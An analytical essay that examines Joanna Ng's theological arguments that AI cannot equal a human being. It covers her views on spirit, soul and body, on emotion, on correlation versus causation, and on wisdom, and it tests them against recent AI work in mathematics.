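# Joanna Ng's theological arguments on the limits of artificial intelligence

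## Who Joanna Ng is and what she assumes

Joanna Ng is a Canadian computer scientist and inventor. She spent more than three decades at IBM, including seven years as head of research at its Canadian laboratory, and then founded an artificial intelligence (AI) start-up. She argues from Christian belief that AI cannot equal a human being and that building machines meant to surpass people is a mistake. Most of her claims about the limits of machines follow from her beliefs about humans, which she takes from the Bible.

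### Her work, and where she sets out her views

Ng comes from a traditional Chinese family that moved from Hong Kong to Canada when she was young. Her parents sent her to university to find a well-educated husband, according to Christianity Today's short profile *Joanna Ng*, and she took computer science only as an elective. She worked at IBM for 35 years. She directed the Centre for Advanced Studies at the IBM Canada Lab from October 2008 to October 2015, according to AI and Faith's *Meet Joanna Ng, AI Pioneer Computer Scientist and Disciple of Jesus*, an interview from 2020 or 2021.

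Ng's post at IBM was in industrial research. The company wanted someone who could turn academic results into products that customers would pay for, she recalled in Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for episode 73*, a podcast interview from soon after the launch of ChatGPT. Her patenting began when an executive stopped the release of a mobile commerce product because IBM had not yet protected the inventions in it. The product yielded eight patents. By 2023 she held 49, according to *Bio Brief*, the biography on her website. IBM also made her a Master Inventor, a title for employees who have a valuable patent record and who screen other people's inventions and coach the inventors.

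She left in 2018 and founded Devarim Design, which works on augmented cognition, or AI designed to extend a person's mental capacity and reduce mental load. She calls the idea "AI for Me". The software works on the user's personal data, and one can measure its benefit by comparing how the user does with and without it. The Christianity Today profile gives the example of a voice assistant that helps health workers with heavy caseloads monitor patients' vital signs and decide what to do first. Ng does not oppose AI as such, and she told the profile's writer that it is nothing to fear if people use it wisely.

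This career qualifies her to speak about how such systems are built and sold. But much of her case depends on whether humans have a spirit, and her career gives her no special authority on that question.

Her fullest written statement is *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today's Tower of Babel* (2020), an essay for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today. It is short and meant for general readers, and it moves quickly over steps that an academic paper would have to defend. The interviews fill some of the gaps. Besides the two already mentioned, the Christian news site Salt&Light published excerpts from a 2021 interview in which she speaks more bluntly than she writes.

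Her most recent major statement is a talk she gave on January 25, 2025, at an online symposium of the American Scientific Affiliation, a network of Christians in the sciences. The official notice, American Scientific Affiliation's *ASA 2025 Winter Symposium*, lists Ng alongside Rosalind Picard, who founded the field of affective computing (the study of machines and emotion) at MIT. Two reports of the talk disagree about what "DW" stands for in Ng's slogan, "DW > AI". Church for Vancouver's *'AI & Christianity'* gives "Divine Wisdom", while AI and Faith's *Divine Will is Superior to AI* gives "Divine Will". Ng's own biography has "Divine Wisdom", which settles it, but the error is a reason to rely on her own words where they exist. An abstract survives for an earlier talk to the same association, in July 2023. According to American Scientific Affiliation's *Annual Meeting Agenda*, Ng asked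 in that talk whether digital infrastructure is truthful, fair and open to audit, which is a different subject from whether machines can match people.

### Narrow, general and super-intelligence

Ng sorts AI into three levels. The first, artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), solves problems in one limited domain. Her examples in the Christianity Today essay are IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess; IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy!; and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. Such a system depends on the data that humans feed it. It analyzes the data statistically to form a general model and uses the model to predict, but it cannot adapt to problems of a different kind.

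Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be comparable to humans. Ng expects it to adapt itself, understand itself, apply what it has learned to new situations, and act on its own initiative. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be superior to humans in every domain. In the Beatrice Institute interview, she explains the difference through Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The judge cannot tell an AGI from the person, while an ASI always does better than the person.

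She often uses "singleton" as another word for ASI. A singleton is a single decision-making agency so powerful that nothing else could threaten it. ASI is defined by ability rather than power, so it could exist without a singleton if several superintelligent systems checked each other. In the essay, Ng attributes the equation of the two to "some scientists". By the Salt&Light interview, she includes it in her own definition and describes ASI as one computer that holds all data about everyone and makes the decisions.

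Her account of AGI is also more demanding than it first looks. It requires a machine to be comparable to humans "holistically", including in self-understanding. In the main argument of *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces and would produce, so a machine could meet his standard without meeting Ng's. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI is near, or possible at all, is about which of these two things the term means. In early 2025, a reporter at Church for Vancouver wrote that experts already saw AGI arriving. At the event covered in the same article, Ng said that AI may give the impression of reasoning but does not reason.

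### What she finds behind Hawking's prediction

Ng sets out her assumptions by contrasting them with those of the physicist Stephen Hawking. She quotes his prediction that AI will take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, will lose the competition. She writes that Hawking presumed a human is only a brain, no different from a computer. In her view, his stance, which she calls popular among AI researchers, presumes evolution, the non-existence of God, and "humanity as no different from objects".

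The Hawking quotation comes from a 2014 interview, and Ng's wording differs slightly from that in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. She quotes him as saying that AI "will" take off, when he said "would". She also ties the remark to the arrival of ASI, whereas the BBC reports a fear of anything that could match or surpass humans. These small changes turn a conditional warning into a forecast. Hawking was also an odd choice to represent people who want to build superintelligence, since he said in the same interview that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

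Stephen Hawking largely held the views Ng ascribes to him. CBS News' *Stephen Hawking* reports a 2011 interview in which he called the brain a computer that stops working when its components fail, and heaven a fairy story. These remarks deny an afterlife and don't mention God, but the view of the person is the one Ng describes. In a 2016 speech, printed in University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. This claim about achievement does not imply that a person is worth no more than an object, and Hawking gave no sign of thinking so.

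His prediction mostly does not depend on these things, so it matters less whether he believed them. He explained his reasoning to the Financial Times, in remarks that the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reproduces. He said that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, while genetic engineering might improve humans but would take about 18 years to show results each time. He concluded that a machine that can improve its own design will pull ahead of humans, who will not catch up.

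Evolution matters to this argument only because it limits how fast humans can change. A reader who rejects evolution and believes that God made humans in their present form should think that human nature changes even more slowly than Hawking supposed, and so should expect a wider gap between people and self-improving machines.

Gretchen Huizinga, who interviewed Ng for the Beatrice Institute, suggested a more charitable link: people who think time alone raised life from nothing to something will expect more time to raise it another level. That may well describe an attitude among technologists, but Hawking's argument depends on deliberate redesign by a machine that is good at design.

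Accepting evolution does not commit anyone to atheism either, and many Christians accept it. Ng has been a guest on the podcast of BioLogos, an organisation that works on questions of science and faith. The page for her episode, BioLogos' *156. Joanna Ng*, also carries a notice for another episode, on evolution, which tells Christians that they don't have to reject their faith or the findings of science. So some people in her own circle hold one of her first two presumptions without the other.

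God's existence does not refute the argument either, because a God who made humans could also have made a world in which they can build something more intelligent than themselves. To rule that out, Ng needs a further claim about what God has reserved for people. Not all religious writers make that claim. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) quotes a statement on AI ethics that treats intelligence which "may one day surpass human capabilities" as a subject for theology and does not suggest that theology rules it out.

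Her diagnosis works better against an earlier assumption, that a machine could reach the human level at all. Hawking supported this assumption with his belief that there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve. In another version he did reason from evolution, arguing that an earthworm's brain works much like a computer and that evolution allows no difference in kind between a worm's brain and a human's, so computers can in principle emulate human intelligence. Someone who believes that God gave humans a spirit can reject that inference.

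After dealing with other objections, Chalmers says that perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance is the view that the brain is not a mechanical system, or that something non-mechanical plays a part in how it works. For this view to count against Hawking's prediction, the human spirit must contribute something to what people can do that no machine can produce by other means. If a machine with no spirit can still design better machines, Hawking's prediction holds.

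One can doubt Hawking's argument without theology. He inferred growing intelligence from the doubling of speed and memory, but Chalmers distinguishes the two. In 2010, Chalmers thought that the bottleneck was software and that hardware trends were a poor guide to it. Philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus also resisted strong claims for machine intelligence without appealing to scripture. People who believe in God often doubt AI too, as Ng does, but neither view requires the other.

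### The four pillars

Against Hawking's presumptions Ng sets four of her own, which she calls "biblical pillars":

1. Humans bear the image of God. This asserts that God exists, gives every person value, and puts the Creator above the creature.
2. God gave humans a mandate to subdue the earth and everything in it (Genesis 1:28), and Ng includes AI.
3. Humans are integrated beings of spirit, soul and body (1 Thessalonians 5:23), and the spirit, the faculty that connects with God, is out of AI's reach.
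4. Humans are beings of love, as God is love. AI should therefore be a tool to serve people, after the example of Jesus, who came to serve (Philippians 2:6–8).

The phrase "image of God" comes from Genesis 1:26–27, where God creates humankind in God's own image. The Bible rarely uses the phrase, as Søes notes in *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, and does not define it. Theologians have read it in three main ways, which Lala (2025) calls substantial, relational and functional. On the substantial reading, the image is something in human nature, such as reason. On the relational reading, it is the relationship between humans and God, or among humans. On the functional reading, it is the task of caring for creation on God's behalf.

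Ng calls the human spirit "the imprint of God's image", which puts her closest to the substantial reading. That reading usually emphasizes reason, but Middleton (2016) notes in *Image of God* that some versions, like Ng's, add spirituality. Lala reports recent studies which find that substantial readings dominated before modern times and that the functional reading has since gained ground. If the image is a faculty, as the substantial reading holds, it makes sense to ask whether a machine could have it. But on the functional reading the image is an office that God assigned to humans, and a more intelligent machine would not take it away.

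The verses Ng cites sometimes support her claims only indirectly. Genesis 1:28 is about the earth and its living creatures, so extending it to AI is her inference, though a natural one. She cites Psalms 8, 57 and 139 for the claim that humans are beings of love, but the passages she picks are about God's love and care for humans. To conclude that humans are themselves loving, she again needs the idea that they are made in the image of a God who loves.

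Two of the pillars, the mandate to rule and the call to love, are about how people ought to use AI and don't establish what it can do. A rider governs a horse that is much stronger, and humans might similarly hold authority over a machine that reasons better than they do, if they could keep that authority.

Ng says that all four are presumptions "based on my faith in God", and that they draw the perimeter within which she forms her views on AI. An endeavour that defies the order of Creator and creature falls outside that perimeter before she has examined how it works. Her conclusions are therefore conditional. If these things are true of humans, certain limits and duties follow for AI. A reader who doubts the presumptions has no reason yet to accept the conclusions, and a Christian who reads the image of God as an office might accept the scriptures but not all of her conclusions.

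Ng could answer that everyone starts from assumptions, and that Hawking introduced his claim about brains and computers with the words "I believe". The reply has some force, since neither side has proved its view of the human being. But evidence could have counted against Hawking's claim, for instance if computers had stalled at some task that brains perform. Nothing a machine does could count against Ng's claim that it has no spirit, unless she names something that only a spirit makes possible.

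In her Christianity Today essay, Ng also makes arguments that do not require faith, including that AI finds correlations but cannot discover causes, that biased data make its results less reliable, and that the pursuit of ASI draws effort away from more useful work. These arguments depend on evidence that anyone can check. Of the pillars, only the one about spirit, soul and body describes something that a machine must lack, and her claim that AI can never equal a human being depends most on that pillar.

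## Why Ng thinks a machine cannot be a person

Ng's claim that AI can never equal a human being rests on a short argument about what a human is made of:

1. A human being is spirit, soul and body.
2. The spirit bears God's image and connects a person with God.
3. AI can copy at most the soul, and it cannot copy the spirit.
4. So AI cannot equal a human being.

If "equal" means having everything that a human has, the conclusion follows, and no machine is a human being, however capable it becomes. But the argument does not settle whether a machine could be a person, because Christians believe in persons who are not human. God the Father and angels have no bodies. Psalm 8, which Ng cites, places humans a little lower than the angels in some translations, so the lack of a human body can't by itself make something inferior. If one of the three parts makes something a person, it is most likely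 the spirit, so Ng's case against machine persons depends almost entirely on what she says about the spirit.

### How the argument changed between 2020 and 2025

In her June 2020 Christianity Today essay, Ng wrote that AI attempts to digitize "a fragment of human intelligence". She did not say how large the fragment might become. A year later she told Salt&Light that a human is "body, mind and spirit" and that intelligence belongs to the mind. She said that cloning even the mind would be very difficult, which is an engineer's estimate and does not rule out that someone might eventually succeed.

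Ng gave the fullest version of this argument in the Beatrice Institute interview. She said that the soul consists of mind, will and emotions, and that AI researchers have so far tried to replicate only the mind. In her view, some parts of the mind can be copied, but not the whole, because mind and spirit are connected. If the spirit contributes to thinking, a machine without one should fall short at some kinds of thought, and she suggests intuition and creative insight. She added that nobody has tried to replicate the spirit, which may be true but is not evidence that it can't be done.

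By January 2025 Ng seems to have changed her position. According to Church for Vancouver, she told the symposium that AI can replicate the human mind, will and emotions, and therefore the soul, but has neither a spirit nor a human body. This concedes much more than she did in the interview, where she held that AI could not replicate part of the mind because of the mind's link to the spirit. Her conclusion that a machine cannot be a person would now hold even if a machine could think, choose and show emotion as well as any person, so it can no longer be used to predict what machines will fail to do.

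How much she conceded is uncertain. The sentence is a reporter's paraphrase, and AI and Faith's account of the same talk contains nothing like it. The Vancouver reporter also reports that Ng denied that AI reasons, and reasoning is surely part of the mind. The two remarks are consistent only if "replicate" means something like "imitate from the outside". In that case she granted that machines may come to behave as if they had a soul, which is a smaller change in her position.

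### Emotion and consciousness

Ng's favourite example of the difference between people and machines is the sight of a starving child. In the essay she writes that emotional AI can process and simulate sadness in limited forms, such as recognizing faces and handling language, but is "unable to elicit emotions" that come from compassion. In the Beatrice Institute interview she says that a picture of such a child brings people to tears because they have a capacity for compassion. She says an engineer could make a machine associate such pictures with sadness, but the result would not come from "a deeper force".

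When Ng says a machine can't "elicit" an emotion, she evidently means that it can't have the emotion itself. The word is confusing because eliciting an emotion usually means bringing it out in someone else, and machines do that. Tyndale University's *Embracing AI*, a Canadian Christian guide, points out that people form emotional bonds with AI.

Ng's point depends on the difference between detecting, simulating and feeling an emotion. Software detects sadness when it compares a face with examples that people have labelled and picks the right label. A chatbot simulates sadness when it tells a mourner that it is sorry, a reply its training made likely. A person who feels sadness has an experience, whether or not anyone else can tell. Ng accepts that machines detect emotions, though she says they fail with people from a different culture. Rosalind Picard, who spoke alongside her in 2025, went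 further and said that AI can't know a user's feelings at all. Picard's claim is reasonable if the software only reads expressions, since people sometimes smile when they are miserable.

Ng is right that better detection and simulation would not prove feeling. In the essay she borrows a question from the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth: if an artificial pearl is a fake pearl, is artificial intelligence real intelligence? Poole and Mackworth argue in their textbook that nobody can fake intelligence, because an agent that behaves intelligently is intelligent. But actors can fake grief, so the comparison with pearls works better for emotion than for intelligence.

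Her explanation of why machines don't feel is much less developed. Associations make humans cry too. A parent who has nursed a sick baby may cry sooner at the photograph than someone who has not, and Ng mentions a "flashed memory" as a trigger. So an association with a causal history can't disqualify the machine. The machine must lack the experience, or the compassion behind it, but she does not say why no machine could have these.

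It is also unclear whether compassion belongs to the soul or the spirit in her scheme. She puts emotions in the soul, and according to the 2025 report, AI can replicate the soul. If compassion is part of the soul, the tears are not evidence of a spirit. If it comes from the spirit, she needs to explain why some animals seem distressed when others suffer, since she reserves the image of God for humans.

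Ng offers no developed theory of consciousness. Her remarks imply that feeling requires more than behaviour and has a source deeper than information processing. She does not say whether consciousness belongs to the soul or the spirit, or how either produces it. The hard problem of consciousness is the puzzle of how matter could give rise to experience. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a supernatural soul would be a convenient answer. But he thinks the same questions arise about the soul unless one accepts a strong form of dualism, in which mind and body are separate things. He concludes that it is unwise to declare that machines will never be conscious selves.

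Even a strong dualist has to explain why God would not give a spirit to a machine. Alan Turing raised this issue in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which Ng takes as the start of AI. To the objection that thinking is a function of an immortal soul, Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if he wished. People who built thinking machines would, like parents, be making places for souls that God creates. Ng could answer that God breathes life into Adam in Genesis and that the Bible promises nothing similar to machines. This gives a believer a reason not to expect God to give a machine a spirit, but it does not show that "AI has no spirit" must always be true.

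### Whether a human has three parts

Ng takes her first premise from 1 Thessalonians 5:23, where Paul prays that God will keep his readers' spirit, soul and body blameless. Theologians call the view that humans consist of these three parts trichotomy. According to the encyclopedia article *Tripartite (theology)*, its defenders conclude from Paul's use of words meaning "whole" and "completely" that he was naming all the components of a human being. They can also cite Hebrews 4:12, which mentions dividing soul from spirit. Most of them consider the spirit the focal point of God's image, as Ng does.

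But a prayer is not meant to list the parts of a human being. Jesus tells his followers to love God with heart, soul, mind and strength (Mark 12:30), and hardly anyone infers that humans have four parts. In Luke 1:46–47, Mary's soul magnifies the Lord and her spirit rejoices in God, which looks like the same thought phrased in two ways. This passage is particularly difficult for Ng because if the soul also praises God, then connecting with God is not the special role of the spirit.

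Logos' *Trichotomy, Dichotomy, and Monism* estimates that far more evangelical scholars today believe humans have two parts, a body and a soul, than believe in trichotomy, which counts the spirit as a third part. The textbook chapter argues for the two-part view, in which "spirit" is another name for the soul, but acknowledges that trichotomy has had many supporters. Cooper (2015) defends a version of the two-part view called dualistic holism, in which body and soul are united during life but separate for a time after death.

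The theologian Anthony Hoekema, whom Ng quotes, rejected the three-part view. His first objection was that it "does violence to the unity of man", according to *Hoekema*, a reader's summary of his book *Created in God's Image*. According to a fortieth-anniversary review from The Gospel Coalition, he also thought that the Bible often uses "soul" and "spirit" interchangeably and that the whole person, including the body, is God's image. Ng quotes him only for the claim that the image is the most distinctive part of the biblical view of humans, so she does not misrepresent him. But he would not have agreed with her that the image is in a separate spirit.

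If Ng gave up the three-part division, the 2025 version of her argument would face a problem, because a machine that replicated the soul would also have replicated the spirit, leaving only the body to set humans apart. But a Christian who believes humans have two parts, body and soul, need not grant that machines can replicate the soul. *Embracing AI* simply says that AI has neither a soul nor the image of God. Ng could say the same and keep her conclusion. The division helps her mainly if she wants to admit that machines may match the human mind.

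### What the image of God implies for machines

Dorobantu explains how the three main readings of the image of God differ in their consequences for AI. The substantive reading (which Lala calls substantial) now has few adherents, he says, because researchers have found many capacities once thought uniquely human in other animals. A machine that could reason would weaken this reading further. Ng avoids this problem by locating the image in the spirit, which is not an intellectual capacity. But this also means she can't support her claim by pointing to things that people do better than machines.

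The functional reading treats the image of God as a task, and Dorobantu asks whether robots that governed the world better than people would then be better images of God. He thinks humans have set a low standard, citing industrial farming and climate change. He answers that the task is priestly as well as practical, drawing on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who taught that humans are to raise the world towards union with God. A machine could therefore manage the atmosphere superbly without fulfilling the priestly part of the task.

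If the image instead lies in relationships with God and other people, a machine would have to be capable of love. Dorobantu doubts that it would be, because people seek each other out as vulnerable and mortal beings, while a machine with backup copies on several computers is close to invulnerable. He also expects AI to be too coldly rational to take the risks that love involves. This second reason has become less convincing since 2022, because chatbots trained on enormous amounts of human writing don't sound coldly rational, whatever may be happening inside them. The point about backups is stronger, but it only describes how engineers usually build machines. Someone could build one that existed in a single copy and could die.

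Hoekema combined the substantive and functional readings. He held that sin damaged humans' gifts and kept people from using them rightly, but did not remove them, so even fallen people bear the image of God. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer concludes that people keep their dignity when their mental powers fade. A Christian who believes this about a woman with dementia has no reason to think that a more intelligent machine threatens anyone's dignity.

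### Bodies and relationships

Other Christians reach Ng's conclusion with arguments about the body. In Christianity Today's *AI Can Preach and Sing. So Why Can’t It Worship God?* (2022), the theologian Simeon Ximian Xu considers Mindar, a robot that preaches in a Japanese Buddhist temple. Xu takes his main argument from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who argues that a mind needs life, and life needs metabolism, the chemical cycles by which an organism maintains itself. A computer can model metabolism but doesn't have one. Xu concludes that AI can't be conscious and so can't worship, since worship requires a conscious person who turns to God in both body and spirit.

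This argument gives critics more to examine than Ng's does. Biologists can study metabolism, and critics can ask what it contributes to a mind. But the claim that consciousness requires metabolism is disputed, and it is awkward for many Christians, who believe that God is conscious without a metabolism. Those who agree with Cooper that the soul outlives the body for a time, and who think it is aware during that time, believe the same of the dead. Christians could still say that God made human consciousness to work through a living body, but then metabolism would not be a requirement for every possible mind.

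There is also a theological case that a machine could be a person. Academic theologians already discuss the possibility of conscious machines, and in 2025 Zygon, a journal of religion and science, published Andrew Proudfoot's prize essay *How to Say Thou to a Conscious Machine*. One argument for counting some androids as persons starts from the idea that people become persons through relationships. Humans readily treat other things as persons, including pets and even rocks, but a rock does not treat them as persons in return. Suppose engineers built an android that understood stories, shared a community's values, kept up friendships over years and treated the people around it as persons. On this view it would be a person too, though not a human one, and it might even come to see itself as dependent on God.

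Nobody has built such an android. The criterion also excludes newborn babies and people in comas, who are persons but can't recognize others as persons in this way. Defenders can reply that humans count automatically while machines must qualify, but then relationships are no longer what makes someone a person. Ng would presumably say that the android imitates relationships without having a spirit to relate with. This disagreement is hard to resolve because she defines the spirit as the faculty that connects with God, and an observer watching the android pray could not see whether it had connected with anyone.

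### What could show that a spirit is present

Researchers can test many claims about machine minds. In an August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how to adapt methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either. She also discusses a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by its questioners. Investigators discovered this by using questioners who did not know the answers.

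No such experiment exists for the spirit. A machine's report of a religious experience proves little, because its training data contain thousands of such reports. The absence of a report would prove no more, since plenty of people never report one and Ng believes they have spirits. A brain scan would not help either, because it detects physical activity and she does not think the spirit is physical. The version of her argument from the Beatrice Institute interview comes closest to allowing a test. If the spirit shapes the mind, there should be mental work that machines never manage, and each success at a task on her list would count against her argument. The version reported in 2025 does not allow even this limited test.

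A believer can reply that the claim was never empirical. Ng believes in the human spirit because she trusts the Bible, and she has never needed a test to know that her neighbour has one. Many reasonable beliefs are like this. No experiment shows that people have equal worth, and few would abandon the belief for that reason. The reply is fair, and it protects her premise from any experimental result. But if even a perfect response to a starving child would not show that software had a spirit, she cannot use the failures of today's machines as evidence that they lack one.

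## Computation, wisdom and divine wisdom

Ng's account of how AI works does not depend on the human spirit, so people can check it. In her view, fitting statistical models to data and using them to predict is all that AI does. "That's it," she says in the Beatrice Institute interview. "It's all math." Across her interviews and talks she infers four limits from this:

1. AI finds correlations but not causes.
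2. It has no standard of truth beyond its data.
3. It simulates reasoning without understanding or purpose.
4. It combines existing material but has no original insights.

She also says, incorrectly, that scientists who know AI all agree it is not intelligent. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell describes a split between people who think AI is smarter than humans and people who think it is nowhere near as smart.

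The claim "It's all math" does not establish any of the four limits by itself, so each limit needs its own evidence. A brain is all cells exchanging signals, and nobody could tell from that description whether brains can do calculus.

### The blood-pressure example

As evidence for the limit on truth, Ng cites a project she did with the University of Maryland on the health records of a couple of million veterans. She says that 95% of them had high blood pressure, so a reading of 165 counted as normal, although a healthy reading is below 130.

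An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the readings average 165, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 21. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% are above 130, as in her account. A program that flags readings more than two standard deviations from the average will accept everything from 123 to 207. It will flag a healthy person at 120 and accept a veteran at 200, who may need urgent treatment.

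The program correctly calculates which readings are common, but the doctor wants to know which are dangerous. A more representative sample would not necessarily help, because an illness can be common throughout a country. The same problem affects another of Ng's examples, an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women. In her Christianity Today essay, she blames unrepresentative data. But data that perfectly represented a company's past hiring could still lead a program to repeat past discrimination.

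An engineer could repair the blood-pressure program by adding the clinical threshold, so that it flags anything above 130, or by adding records of what later happened to the patients and having it predict strokes. The data would include 100,000 people without high blood pressure (five percent of two million), which is enough for a comparison. The program would probably find more strokes among people at 165 than among people at 120, however common 165 was.

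Ng concludes that AI has an "incapacity to handle independent truths". That is too strong, since the program applies the threshold correctly once it has been given one. But the repairs support a weaker claim, that the standard has to come from outside the blood-pressure readings, because someone had to supply the threshold or choose strokes as the thing to predict.

People need an outside standard too. A doctor who had seen only these veterans, and never learned what became of them, might also think 165 was normal. Other doctors know better because researchers followed patients over time, so the threshold itself came from data. Ng's field uses "truth" for this kind of standard. The notes to her BioLogos episode define "ground truth" as information or data used as a reference point for measuring how well a program performs.

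Health data can show that a treatment lowers the risk of a stroke, but no health record contains the judgement that strokes are bad and worth preventing. The aim of keeping people well comes from somewhere else. Ng would have a better argument if she relied on this.

Pablo Ruz Salmones, another Christian technologist, makes a similar claim about chatbots in Christianity Today's *Christians Are Asking ChatGPT About God. Is This Different From Googling?* (2023). He says that large language models by definition have no source of truth. He has a point about their basic training, which rewards them for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. But that writing includes medical guidelines, so a chatbot can tell a veteran that 165 is high. It gets the standard from other people's research, as most of us do.

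### Correlation and causation

Ng writes in the essay that machines by design "can only find correlations, not discover causality". If patients with very low blood pressure die sooner than others, the low pressure might be killing them, or a serious illness might be causing both the low pressure and the deaths. The records may fit both explanations equally well. Researchers can often settle such questions by assigning patients to treatments at random and seeing what changes.

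So Ng is right about a program that only fits patterns in records. But some AI learns by acting. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, observes the result and adjusts. Ng recommends textbooks on this method in the Beatrice Institute interview. AlphaGo, one of her examples of narrow AI, improved partly by playing against itself and learning what its moves led to. Real experiments are slower and more expensive than games of Go, but a program can learn from them in the same way.

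This weakens Ng's claim that machines, by design, can't discover causes. If a program changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and detects a change in the result, it has found something that affects the result, even if it can't explain why.

Language models can also learn about causes from text, such as that smoking causes cancer, because people did the studies and wrote them up. It is harder to establish whether a model can reason about causes, since it may reach the right answer by a shortcut. Mitchell describes a system that did very well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do this when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the correct answers. A good test score alone would have hidden this shortcut, and Ng's warning about correlation applies to cases like this.

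### Insight and understanding

Ng spoke to the Beatrice Institute soon after ChatGPT launched and said the best generative AI could do was "to synthesize data". She recommended it as a companion for creative work but said that the insight comes from a human, and that AI can't think from first principles as humans can.

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because people can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture that experts had failed to prove for 60 years. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the AI used a method that no human had thought of. Price could hardly have supplied the insight himself.

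The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a more famous case. Under this conjecture, all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some known as trivial zeros, lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a research version of its model Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the minimum proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said the work showed that AI is "capable of doing interesting mathematical research" and does not just solve problems people give it.

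Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Three months later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four kinds of machine check, including one with independently written software, and none found an error. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. It is hard to think of a clearer case of reasoning from first principles, though Alpöge and Claude discovered the proof in a much less orderly way.

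According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Ng's view that the human has the insight and the AI is a companion fits the start of this work better than the end.

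Ng could reply that Claude only recombined mathematics that people had already written. Mitchell discusses a similar case, in which an AI joined two areas of mathematics in a new way to solve a problem left by Paul Erdős. She considers it creative to combine two unexpected things and get something that works. But she recalls a program from the 1970s that produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, from which a person had to pick the few interesting ones. She does not know how many failed attempts the newer system made. Human mathematicians also build on what they have read and discard most of their attempts, so recombination can't rule out insight in a machine unless it also rules it out in people.

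These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI has no original insights, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence about whether AI understands. One of Mitchell's principles for testing AI is to separate performance (what a system shows on a test) from competence (what it can actually do). In the abstract for Ng, Picard and Schuurman's *About AI & Christianity* (2025), Ng writes that AI does "probabilistic pattern matching" that simulates reasoning "without semantic understanding or purpose".

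The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that simulates addition produces the actual sum. Reasoning is more like addition than like a rainstorm, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Researchers can test for understanding if it means being able to explain why a proof works, adapt it to a new problem and find the mistake in a faulty version, but not if Ng means an inner experience of grasping the meaning.

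People can also have a correct proof without fully understanding it. Alpöge released this one before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for Thorne's talk on the proof. By then they could be confident that the proof was correct, but many wanted to understand why it was.

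Ng's point about purpose holds up better. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, whereas Claude worked on it because people asked it to, and nobody has shown that it cared about the answer.

### Wisdom and the two meanings of "why"

Even if machines have insights, Ng does not think they have wisdom, which she considers more important. In the essay she says that intelligence answers the "what", with efficiency, capacity and accuracy, while wisdom answers the "why". She includes a moral compass, sound judgement, prudence, compassion and intuition in wisdom. She told Salt&Light that intelligence is "way below" wisdom because it is only a way of processing information.

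The question "why" can ask for a cause, as in why a man had a stroke, or for a reason or purpose, as in why his doctors should treat him. Ng means causes when she says that AI can never answer why, but she mostly means purposes when she says that wisdom does. For example, she told AI and Faith that people can use AI for love, pride, greed or evil and that the gospel provides a better "why". A machine could get much better at finding causes without becoming any wiser, just as a poisoner can know what causes death without being wise.

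The distinction between intelligence and wisdom makes sense whether or not one shares Ng's faith. Clever people make foolish decisions, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still give bad advice about a marriage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Proof-checking software such as Lean can test a proof, but no program can confirm that someone was right to forgive their brother.

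Ng borrows a further distinction from the psychologist Mark McMinn. Conventional wisdom is "living a good and effective life", while critical wisdom deals with complexity and paradox and requires "exceptional discernment and creativity". A daughter follows conventional wisdom when she keeps her promises and looks after her father. She needs critical wisdom if she has promised never to put him in a nursing home but can no longer keep him safe in his own home. Ng uses this distinction to show how much a machine would have to match, but she does not argue that machines are incapable of critical wisdom.

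Many of the qualities Ng lists can be observed in behaviour. Researchers could judge prudence by how decisions turn out, and discernment by whether a system recognizes when it is probably wrong. They could also test intuition, if it means finding the right idea before being able to justify it. A moral compass is harder to test because the judges have to agree on the right answers. Researchers can observe kind behaviour but not the feeling of compassion behind it.

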